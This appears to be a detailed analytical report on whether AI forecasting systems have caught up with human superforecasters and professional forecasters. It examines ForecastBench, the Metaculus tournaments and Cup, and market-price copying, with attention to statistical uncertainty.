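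The institute tested the whole method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. The adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, against 0.64 for raw Brier scores. Comparing adjusted scores is clearly better than comparing raw ones, but the simulation doesn't show that the adjustment can measure a difference of 0.01 between groups who answered questions two years apart.

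### From a clear human lead to a narrow one

In July 2024 all the forecasters answered the same questions, so the first results needed no adjustment. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public for a set of 200 questions, and took each group's median as its forecast. The superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121, and the best language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122.

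The 95% confidence intervals for the superforecasters (0.076 to 0.116) and Claude (0.099 to 0.146) overlap, but the difference in their scores was statistically significant (p < 0.001) because the 2024 test compared them question by question. Hard questions tend to worsen everyone's score, and comparing forecasters on the same questions removes much of that shared variation. This made the test much more sensitive than a comparison between different sets of questions.

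Claude did better than the public on dataset questions, scoring 0.138 against 0.153 (lower is better). It did worse on market questions, scoring 0.107 against 0.089, even though its prompt included the market's forecast. The best model without the market's forecast scored 0.136 overall. Adding recent news articles to the prompts did not improve the results.

By October 2025 the public's median had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. The best model was now GPT-4.5, with an adjusted score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. GPT-4, which came out almost two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year.

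The institute then opened the tournament board to outside teams. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a January 2026 update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that two of these teams tied for second place. One was xAI, which gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model search tools and averaged eight of its forecasts. The other was Cassi, a forecasting company whose system combines several models. The superforecasters' lead had narrowed to 0.017, or roughly a year of progress at the recent rate.

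Adjusted scores and original scores are on different scales. The estimated gap between the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 was 0.020, but subtracting the superforecasters' original score of 0.096 from GPT-4.5's adjusted score of 0.101 gives only 0.005. Adjusted scores also change over time. The superforecasters' adjusted score was 0.081 in October 2025 and 0.086 in March 2026, although their forecasts haven't changed since July 2024.

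In March 2026 the institute changed the scale again. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index, which is

(1 − √Brier score) × 100

On the index, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 and a perfect one scores 100. The superforecasters scored 70.6 and the two best AI systems 67.9. These scores are not percentages of questions answered correctly. Kučinskas and colleagues retracted a claim that the index is strictly proper. On a single question, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% can expect a higher score by saying 100%.

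The index changes with the pool of questions, so comparing scores from different dates can be misleading. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the average difficulty of the pool rose by 37%. The Cassi system's August score of 76.6 was 3.7 points below the superforecasters' April score, but a point above their score on the same day's leaderboard.

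| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 round | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Original Brier score |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) | Adjusted Brier score |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 (Cassi and Grok 4.20) | Adjusted Brier score |
| March 2026 | 70.6 | 67.9 (Cassi and Grok 4.20) | Brier Index |

### Forecasts of when AI would catch up

Karger and colleagues made a first attempt at predicting parity by relating models' accuracy to the computing used to train them. They estimated that models would match superforecasters at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but the 95% interval ran from about 10²⁶ to almost 10²⁹.

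Later estimates came from fitting a straight line to the best model scores over time and extending it to the superforecasters' score. The October 2025 estimate was that models would match superforecasters in November 2026. Bastani and colleagues compared this with two informal predictions from a podcast. The statistician Nate Silver had expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen had expected it to take one or two.

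| Estimate made | Central date for parity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | November 2026 | January 2026 to November 2027 |
| March 2026, using the Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 to January 2028 |
| March 2026, using the Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 to May 2028 |

The estimate moved four months later between January and March, even though the same two AI systems led the field in both months. Changing the scale moved it another two months, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. The intervals are wide, but they leave out a major source of uncertainty. Kučinskas and colleagues explain that the intervals assume progress will stay linear and cover only the error in fitting the line to a small number of leading models.

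People expected parity later than the trend lines indicated. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. One superforecaster, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, predicted that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard".

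On 16 July 2026, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity, earlier than every central estimate for overall parity. The separate estimates for dataset and market questions were fairly accurate. In both October and January, the institute predicted parity on dataset questions in June 2026, and it says AI systems reached it in May. For market questions, it predicted March 2026 in October and August 2026 in January, and Cassi's system first passed the superforecasters on 29 June.

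The overall estimates are harder to grade. All four intervals include July 2026, but each is about two years wide, so this was likely. The lines were also meant to estimate when the best AI score would equal the superforecasters', while the July announcement reported only that the difference was too small to detect. The jump in the first half of 2026 also partly reflects a difference in the systems being compared. The October trend used models with simple prompts and no access to news, which Bastani and colleagues said probably understated what AI could do. The systems that reached parity came from outside teams that were free to add search and combine several models.

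### What the July 2026 result shows

The institute tested each leading system against the hypothesis that it was as accurate as the superforecasters. It used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the questions at random to see how much the result depends on which ones were included. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05 before concluding that two forecasters differ in accuracy.

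A p-value of 0.14 means that if the DeepMind system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. The p-values are lower for the systems that rank below Cassi's, so the test appears to measure whether the superforecasters were better. If so, values below 0.5 imply that all four systems were still slightly behind the superforecasters overall.

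Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The gap in the DeepMind result is about 1.1 standard errors. If the errors are roughly symmetrical, a true gap twice the observed one would fit the data about as well as no gap. The July announcement reports no equivalence test like the one Schoenegger and colleagues ran on their crowd of models.

More AI forecasts can't remove all of this uncertainty, because the human sample is small. Dominus calculates a 95% interval of about ±0.017 for the superforecasters' adjusted market score. Market questions make up half of the overall score, so the 57 human results alone add more than ±0.008 of uncertainty to it. That is half the gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems in early 2026.

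The best of many entries is also likely to have been lucky. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested more than 500 combinations of models and methods, and a few would score well by chance even if none was as good as a superforecaster. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who made this point before the parity claim was made. Early leads can disappear as more questions resolve. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March 2026, but three of them had dropped below by mid-April.

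Luck is a less convincing explanation for the July dataset results, in which 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. These results were not independent, since the top three submissions all came from one company, Torchcast, and the systems answered many of the same questions. Still, the institute's conclusion that many AI systems probably beat superforecasters on dataset questions is better supported than its claim of overall parity.

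The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It warned that the rankings might change as more questions resolved, and that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time.

An earlier claim did not need the extrapolation. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system as indistinguishable from superforecasters after testing it on the questions they had answered in 2024. Those questions had already resolved, so this was a backtest and open to leakage. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists backtest scores of 0.108 for an AI and 0.111 for the superforecasters on resolved ForecastBench rounds, but does not treat such results as conclusive. The 2026 claim avoided this problem by using live questions, but the superforecasters had never seen those questions.

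### Good Judgment's objections

Eight days after the parity announcement, Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, published a reply. *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared improving AI systems with "a frozen human baseline from a single 2024 engagement". Good Judgment sells forecasts to governments and companies and would lose business if its clients decided that AI was as good. The institute has an interest too, since a claim of parity draws attention to its benchmark. Most of the dispute is about the test's design, which outsiders can check.

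An old measurement of human skill can still be useful if the skill hasn't changed much. The change in conditions for the AI systems is a larger problem. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that developers now know the data sources and the form of the dataset questions, and can prepare their systems accordingly. The superforecasters saw these questions for the first time in 2024. The difficulty adjustment can't correct for this, because a system that has practised on a template scores better on questions that are no easier for anyone else.

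Good Judgment's second objection is that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", whereas its own forecasters discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives. In its April critique, it had said outright that they did not work in teams. According to Karger and colleagues, each superforecaster answered 20 questions alone during the first half of a nine-day exercise. They then moved to a group stage in which they could read one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss every question, and answer extra ones. This gave them only a few days to discuss many questions, whereas the teams that won the IARPA tournaments were standing ones. On average, eight people answered each question, and Good Judgment says that even its basic commissions use 16 or more.

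The benchmark is likely to understate what superforecasters can do at their best, because better teamwork would probably have improved their score. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected instead that comparing one model with the median of a group was unfair to the model. That objection was reasonable for the GPT-4.5 comparison, but it applies less to systems such as Cassi's and xAI's, which combine several forecasts of their own.

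The effect of updating is less clear. Neither side could revise its forecasts in ForecastBench. Frequent updating is strongly associated with accuracy among human forecasters, but an AI system can easily reread the news every hour. A test that allowed updating might favor either side, and it would be closer to how decision-makers use forecasts.

The third objection is to the questions themselves. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where data are scarce, and that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict a city's temperature next month. The institute largely agrees about the dataset questions. It says language models may be better at looking up data and working out base rates, and that market questions are in some ways a better test because they often require judgment about one-off events.

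Good Judgment doubts that the market questions are so different. It cites two of the institute's examples, whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can approach both with sports or climate data. Many other market questions leave little room for judgment because the answer is nearly settled. According to Dominus, the market's probability is within five percentage points of 0 or 100% for about half of all market questions.

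ForecastBench also leaves out whole categories of question. Forecasters on it give only the probability of a Yes, while most of Good Judgment's client work calls for probabilities across several outcomes or a range of values. It has no questions about what would happen if a government chose one policy over another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that when the institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The institute's staff thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and were preparing a new test.

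These gaps limit what we can infer about judgment from the parity result, but they don't show that superforecasters would win on the missing questions. Good Judgment says it has not found that language models match superforecasters in its client work, but admits that the sample is small. It published no scores from that work with its reply. It also cited Metaculus' finding that professional forecasters led AI "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That finding is out of date, because *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the professionals' lead in the summer contest was too small to distinguish from chance.

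The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, with new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. As of early December, it had not published results from that round. Good Judgment expects that a round with the same design would only "reset the clock", and has proposed a continuing contest with updates, varied formats and questions from decision-makers.

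Even repeating the 2024 design would allow a much better comparison, because people and current AI systems would answer the same questions at the same time. In 2024, a difference of 0.026 was more than three standard errors, so an equally precise new round could probably detect a gap of 0.017, the superforecasters' lead in early 2026. Detecting a lead of 0.005 for either side would require many more questions.

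## Metaculus: bots against professional forecasters and the open field

Since 2024 Metaculus has run live contests in which people and current AI systems answer the same questions in the same weeks, so their scores can be compared without estimating whether one year's questions were harder than another's. Professional forecasters have led in every published comparison. Their lead was large up to mid-2025, but in the spring and summer of 2026 it was too small to distinguish from luck. Metaculus also runs a Cup open to anyone, human or AI, which an AI won for the first time in September 2026. The contest with the professionals is a stricter test than the Cup, although the Cup got more attention.

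Metaculus has interests on both sides of the comparison between bots and Pros. It offers its Pros' services to clients, who might not pay for them if bots were as good, and it promotes its benchmark as a guide to when people can trust AI forecasts.

### How the paired tournaments work

Each of these seasons has two overlapping tournaments. In one, developers enter bots that answer a few hundred questions. In the other, ten Pros answer about 100 of the same questions, which Metaculus picks largely at random. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. All the answers were due within about five months.

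The Pros had three days to forecast each question, and the bots had the last hour and a half of that period, according to Metaculus's spring analysis. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts, so they could not copy them. The Pros could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. Only the forecast standing when the question closed counted, so neither side could gain by following the news for weeks afterwards.

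Metaculus ranks the bots on questions that the Pros don't answer, and the top ten become the bot team. With so many bots, some will do well on any set of questions by luck, so choosing the team by scores on the questions both groups answer would make the bots look better than they are. The ten Pros form the other team. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. On a question with a numerical answer, it is the average of their probability distributions.

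The head-to-head score for one question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are the ones the teams gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose an event happens after the Pros gave it 60% and the bots gave it 49%. The ratio is about 0.82, and the bots score about −20. Metaculus averages these scores over all the shared questions. If every question had a yes-or-no answer, an average of −20 would mean that the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it. This 82% is a geometric average, because averaging logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios together and taking a root. For numerical questions the conversion is looser, since the score compares how much probability each team put close to the answer.

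### Six seasons against the Pros

Wilson lists the scores for all six seasons, and Metaculus' earlier analyses give 95% intervals for the first five. The summer interval below was calculated from the published p-value.

| Season | Bots' head-to-head score | 95% interval | Bots' probability as a share of the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 91% |
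| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | over 99% |

The first four seasons show no trend. Language models improved a lot between mid-2024 and mid-2025, yet the bots' last two scores in that period were worse than their first two. The intervals are so wide that, as Metaculus points out, the bots' true score might have been about −15 throughout. Metaculus's headlines at the time were less cautious. It called its report on the last quarter of 2024 "Bots Are Closing The Gap" and its report on the next quarter "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". The improvement behind the first headline was 2.4 points, about a third of its standard error.

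New question types explain most of the dip in early 2025. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, but in the first quarter of 2025 Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions. According to Wilson and Bash, the bots scored −37.5 on the multiple-choice questions and −9.8 on the yes-or-no questions. On yes-or-no questions alone, the bots' first four scores were −11.3, −8.9, −9.8 and −14.8, which still show no sign of the bots gaining on the Pros.

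The bots and the Pros may both have improved. Metaculus kept one simple bot, running GPT-4o, in all four tournaments. It placed 4th of 55 bots in the first, 17th of 44 in the second, 44th of 45 in the third and 82nd of 96 in the fourth. If its skill stayed roughly the same, the other bots must have got much better. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed the model slightly over the year and Metaculus changed the prompt and news source. The Pros were also getting practice as a team. Those Metaculus asked said that learning to work together and borrowing each other's methods had helped them more than AI tools had.

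ForecastBench has the opposite weakness, because its human scores all date from July 2024. A human team that keeps practising is a fairer opponent, but the head-to-head score then poorly measures how fast AI is improving, because it changes only when one side improves faster than the other.

Most developers also avoided OpenAI's o1 model in the first quarter of 2025 and its successor o3 in the second because of their cost. Metaculus' own bots used these models with one web search and a short prompt, and came first and second in those tournaments. The typical competitor therefore performed well below what the best available models could do, and the early scores partly reflected developers' budgets.

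### The jump in 2026

Metaculus held a bot tournament in autumn 2025, but its series of Pro comparisons has no result for that season. The bots' score rose from −20.03 in the previous comparison to −1.25 in spring 2026. This improvement of almost 19 points is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. But the missing result makes it impossible to tell whether the bots caught up steadily or all at once.

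Better bots probably account for most of the change. Metaculus' o3 bot came second of 96 in mid-2025 but was outside the top 20 of 173 in spring 2026, although its prompt had hardly changed. The strongest developers had also stopped economising on models. In a Metaculus survey, the ten best-placed respondents outside its own staff all reported using GPT-5.2 or a later model. After the autumn tournament, Metaculus concluded that the choice of scaffold, the software around the model, made a much larger difference once everyone was using leading models.

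The bots improved by similar amounts on multiple-choice questions, where their score went from −32.9 to −5.02, and on numerical ones, where it went from −23.2 to 3.47. They beat the Pros only on numerical questions, of which there were fewer than 30. Some bots have had a technical advantage on these questions. If the answer must be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers. Metaculus found developers doing this to raise their scores. People can't easily do the same, because the Metaculus website makes them draw their forecasts by hand. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that removes the advantage, but only when it notices the problem. On yes-or-no questions the bots scored −2.51, very close to the Pros.

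The Pros may have been better in the spring than the average scores show. They outscored the bots on 64% of the questions. If the teams were equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would occur only about once in a hundred tournaments. The bots nearly made up the difference by winning their questions by larger margins.

However, counting wins is misleading because it favours the more extreme forecaster. Suppose one team says 97% and the other 95%. The bolder team gains about 2 points if the event happens and loses about 51 if it doesn't, so it can win nine questions out of ten and still be the worse forecaster. Many small wins and a few large losses would fit a Pro team that was slightly too confident, or unlucky on a handful of questions. In either case, the head-to-head average measures accuracy better than the win count.

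In summer 2026 the bots' score was −0.26. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring one but less precise, and Wilson found no significant change between the two (p = 0.784). Weighting the seasons by their precision gives a combined score of about −1, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. That interval means the bots gave the actual outcome between 96% and 102% of the probability the Pros gave it.

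This is more informative than simply failing to find a difference. The Pros may still be slightly better, but a lead as large as the one they had in mid-2025 is well outside the interval. The result is consistent with the parity that the Forecasting Research Institute reported on ForecastBench in July.

The spring tournament stopped taking questions in April, but Metaculus did not publish the result until 2 September, in Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Until then, the latest published comparison with the Pros showed the bots trailing by 20 points, so Good Judgment could still cite a large human lead in July. Someone using this series as an early warning would have had an out-of-date answer for months.

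### Level teams with unequal members

When Metaculus compared forecasters as individuals, all ten Pros ranked above every bot in the first two quarters of 2025, nine did in spring 2026, and four did in summer 2026. The Pro and bot teams were nevertheless almost level in spring 2026.

This is probably because averaging helped the bots more than it helped the Pros. Suppose an event has a true chance of 80%. Ten Pros who have discussed the question all say 80%. Of ten bots working separately, five say 70% and five say 90%. Each Pro can expect to beat a bot that says 70% by about 2.6 points and a bot that says 90% by about 4.4. But the median of the ten bots is 80%, the same as the Pros', so the teams tie.

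The spring scores fit this explanation. The top-ranked bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25. The Pros had less to gain from a median because they could already see one another's forecasts. This also means the individual ranking doesn't compare unaided people with bots, since each Pro could consult nine colleagues, while the bots had no access to the Pros or to each other's hidden forecasts.

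The ranking also adds up points instead of averaging them, so it penalises bots that break down and miss questions. A bot from Preseen, a forecasting start-up, averaged 23.2 points on the 71 questions it answered, which was better than six of the Pros, but it placed 15th. Its average is uncertain, with an interval from about 11 to 35, and the bot may have missed hard questions. Still, the claim that nine Pros beat every bot depends partly on how reliably the bots ran, which matters to users but is different from accuracy.

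The fall from nine Pros to four looks large for a season in which the team score moved by only a point. That number depends on the score of the single best bot, which would have tended to rise by luck alone as the field grew from 173 bots to 274. Metaculus warns that comparing more individuals makes it more likely that some will rank too high or too low, and it treats the team comparison as more rigorous.

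Larger teams of bots did not outperform smaller ones. In the spring data, teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2 against the Pros. Beyond ten, the score got worse until it levelled off at around 50 bots. In summer, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, equivalent to giving the actual outcome about 89% of the probability the Pros gave it.

Adding forecasters to a team helps only if their errors differ enough to cancel out and they aren't much worse than the existing members. Many of the lower-ranked bots met neither condition. In spring, more than a third of the field were Metaculus' own bots, which all used nearly the same prompt, often with older models. Their mistakes were likely to be similar, and a median can't remove an error that most of the team shares. The parity result therefore applies to a small team of bots that had done well on about 200 other questions. Combining forecasts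 from every available bot would likely give considerably worse results.

The spring team's lead over its top-ranked member probably came from averaging, so it doesn't mean that any bot had become better at weighing evidence. A single AI system making a decision wouldn't have that advantage unless someone built averaging into it.

### Single models on a standard prompt

Metaculus also tracks what models can do without a developer's extra work. In February 2026 it renamed its AI contests FutureEval and added a continuous leaderboard. It gives each major model the same prompt on most of its open questions and scores the answers as events unfold, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. A new model from OpenAI or Google can't rise because of better software built around it, so the leaderboard measures the models' own progress more cleanly than the tournaments do.

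At the launch, Metaculus (2026) projected that models would pass its community of forecasters by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. Teams of bots had almost caught the Pros in the tournament already running at the time. On these figures, better software, selection and averaging put the best teams more than a year ahead of single models given a standard prompt.

That estimate of the gap is rough, because the 2027 date comes from extending a trend. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covers forecasting, put the gap at only about six months in November 2026 and predicted that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude would match top humans by the end of the year. The post gives no basis for the six-month figure. The figure may also refer to the versions people use, which can search the web freely and could do better than the same models on a fixed prompt.

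The spring tournament gives some reason to expect slower progress from simple prompts, because newer models did not always forecast much better than older ones. Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt but different models or search tools. GPT-5.1 came first, with an average of 11.3 points against the others. But o3, which had clearly won the same comparison in mid-2025, came fourth with 8.5, almost level with the newer GPT-5.2 at 8.6. The intervals overlap, so the order could easily change with other questions.

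### The Metaculus Cup

In the Cup, by contrast, hundreds of people and a growing number of bots compete as individuals for several months. In summer 2026 they had to predict the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship would spread to at least five people who had not been on board. Entrants can revise their forecasts, and those whose forecasts stay closest to the truth for longest earn the most points.

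Metaculus' o1 bot had an early success in the first quarter of 2025, when the contest was called the Quarterly Cup. It placed 25th of 617, in the top 5%. Wilson and Bash doubted that the bot was as good as its rank suggests. Some entrants had answered only one question, and since the ranking adds up points, a bot that answers everything will finish above many people who are just as accurate. Luck also played a clear part. One of the 42 questions was how high the better of Metaculus' two bots would rank. The o1 bot, then in 34th place, predicted its own ranking much better than the crowd did, and the points from that question lifted it to 25th.

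Metaculus' simple bots improved little in the next three Cups. They placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 in the autumn and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. All three results were in the top 7%, but among entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bots were in the bottom half every time.

More elaborate systems did much better. In the spring 2026 Cup, Preseen's AI finished third behind two humans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concluded that, given the large role of luck, humans and AIs were in "a statistical dead heat". But a contest dominated by luck can't establish whether the two are equal or one is ahead.

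*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AIs held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August, two weeks before the end of the summer Cup. On 5 September AIs finished first, second and fifth. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AIs took the top two places. The Hindustan Times identifies the winner as a bot built by Jeffrey Liang, who says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them, including FutureSearch, which finished fifth. Preseen, third in the spring, did not make the top five.

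A Cup has only about 50 questions, and the margins at the top are small compared with the points a single question can earn. On 20 August the leader had 661 points and the runner-up had 621. A forecaster who gives 60% to something that happens, when everybody else gives it 40%, gains about 40 points on that question.

The spring contest between bots and Pros gives an idea of how much luck to expect over a whole Cup. The difference between the two teams varied by about 18 points from question to question. If the difference between two equally good entrants varied as much, the gap between their totals after 50 questions would have a standard deviation of about 130 points. The gap between first and fifth place on 20 August was 128. The comparison is approximate because the Cup scores forecasts over time and not just at closing. But individuals usually differ from each other more than teams do,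 which would make luck even more important.

The number of entrants adds to the problem. If ten AIs and ten humans of equal skill were in contention, AIs would take the first two places about one time in four, and at least three of the top five half the time. The September result would be unsurprising if the best AIs and the best human entrants were equally skilled, if the AIs were somewhat better, or if they were somewhat worse but more numerous. The rise from 25th place to first is still meaningful, because several different AIs reached the top places in two successive Cups, and they are unlikely to have all been lucky.

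The next Cup won't settle the matter soon, because Metaculus (2026) scheduled it to run from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* described Cassi, the company near the top of ForecastBench, as the highest-ranked AI on Metaculus' leaderboard, without specifying which one.

De Neufville compares the Cup placings to "exhibition results". He works with Preseen, so he has a reason to promote AI forecasting, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, and his explanation complicates the use of forecasting accuracy as a sign of judgment. He believes that AI's judgment is generally worse than people's, but that judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to think. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half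 an hour research that would take him a week, and for one Cup question Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If he is right, the bots may have matched the Pros by doing more research, which left them less need for judgment.

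## Whether AI forecasters know more than the market price

ForecastBench gives its entrants the market price for each market question, and a system can score well on these questions by repeating that price. The price reflects evidence that other people have already weighed. A system that copies it doesn't weigh the evidence itself, so its score doesn't show how well it would do on questions without a market, and most decisions that call for judgment have no market.

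Suppose a market has priced 100 questions. On 90 of them, the price is 90% and so is the true chance. On the other ten, the price is 30% but the true chance is 60%. A copier submits the price every time. A corrector submits the price on the 90 questions and 60% on the ten mispriced ones. An independent forecaster never looks at the price, researches every question, and misses the true chance by 15 percentage points each time. Their expected Brier scores are:

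| Forecaster | 90 well-priced questions | 10 mispriced questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.090 | 0.330 | 0.114 |
| Corrector | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.105 |
| Independent forecaster | 0.1125 | 0.2625 | 0.1275 |

The copier beats the independent forecaster without weighing any evidence. The corrector has information that the market price lacks, but it leads the copier by only 0.009. A test would need more than 400 questions of this mix for that lead to reach twice its standard error.

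### Signs of copying

GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, according to Good Judgment, which took the figure from the October 2025 post by Bastani and colleagues. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts rose and fell exactly with the prices. Some of this is unavoidable, because about half of ForecastBench's market questions are nearly settled and any competent forecaster will give those a probability near 0% or 100%. But 0.994 is still unusually high. Dominus calculated the correlation for 531 sets of forecasts and found only nine above 0.99.

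ForecastBench also runs its own simple models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared 30 of these paired runs. The median score without the price was 51.5 on the Brier Index, barely better than saying 50% every time. With the price it was 68.1, but copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The models got nearly all their accuracy from the price, and their changes to it made the forecasts slightly worse. They had no search tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much the leading systems depend on prices.

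The best model in the 2024 round also did worse than the market prices in its prompt. *AIA Forecaster* points out that the model scored 0.109 on market questions, while the prices scored 0.096.

The superforecasters saw market prices too, and some relied on them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Accepting a good price can be sensible, and the resulting score is misleading only if someone treats it as a measure of independent skill.

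### The copier line

In August 2026, Dominus calculated the score a ForecastBench entry would get by copying the market price, which the leaderboard doesn't show, and tested every entry against the market. ForecastBench scores market questions relative to the market's error, so an entry identical to the market would score exactly zero before rescaling. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

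The correction accounts for entries that beat the market by luck. If all 527 entries were exactly as good as the market, a test with a 2.5% false positive rate would still show about 13 as significantly better. Most entries were clearly worse than the market, leaving 90 that might have been equal to it. Dominus found two entries significantly ahead, about the number expected by chance among those 90.

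Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries on average. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. With 527 tests, the threshold is about 0.0001 for the smallest p-value and about 0.0002 for the second smallest. Any p-value below its threshold counts as a discovery, as do all smaller ones. Two entries were ahead of the market, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017), but neither counted as a discovery. Cassi's result would have counted only if at least 42 other entries had done about as well.

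Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system should also be tested without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the Forecasting Research Institute chose as its human benchmark in 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had risen to the top of the same leaderboard. A system can reach the top partly by luck, which is what the correction is meant to account for. The superforecasters' result is therefore more trustworthy, despite its higher p-value. They beat the market by 0.017, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035.

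The test compared the 442 entries with a later price than the one they were given, though Dominus describes them as worse than "the price they were handed". Forecasters see a price from ten days before their forecasts are due, while ForecastBench scores them against the price on the due date. Across 3,175 questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would score about 0.008 worse than the market, so it could be among the 442.

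Dominus's comparison with a forecaster that copies the older price is fairer, although it doesn't account for luck. In that comparison, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) did no better than the copier. The superforecasters scored 4.7 index points higher than the copier, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 higher.

These scores can't show how an entry reached its forecasts. For one anonymous system in the top 30, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. The system may have copied the market, but a good independent forecaster would also often be close to the market price when that price is accurate.

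### Tests that withhold the price

Researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater, who built the AIA Forecaster, tested it without access to prices by blocking it from the main market sites. Every night for a week in August 2025, it forecast 250 live questions from a prediction market. On the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, its Brier score was 0.1002 and the market's was 0.1111. The researchers say that 64 markets are too few to show which forecasts better.

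The live test ruled out leakage, but it covered only events settled within eleven days, and the system could still have read news articles that quoted the odds. It depended on the news, since without search it scored 0.3609, much worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

In a larger backtest, the market was more accurate than the AI. The test used 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology, with five forecast dates for each. The market scored 0.1106 and the AI 0.1258, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two forecasts, with about a third of the weight on the AI, scored 0.106. If the market price implied 50% and the AI forecast 70%, this average would be about 57%. Because the average was more accurate than the market alone, the AI seems to have had some information that the price did not reflect.

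Leakage of later information into the search results could produce the same pattern, because a market price from before the event can't reflect the outcome. The researchers estimated that 1.65% of search results contained such information. When they replaced the most suspect forecasts on ForecastBench questions with 50%, the score worsened by less than 1%. Leakage therefore probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, but even a small leak would matter because the average beat the market by only about 0.005.

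The system did better against ForecastBench's markets. In a backtest on the market questions from the 2024 round, it scored 0.085 without using the market price, beating the price's score of 0.096. The researchers consider these markets easier to beat, which makes the result less impressive.

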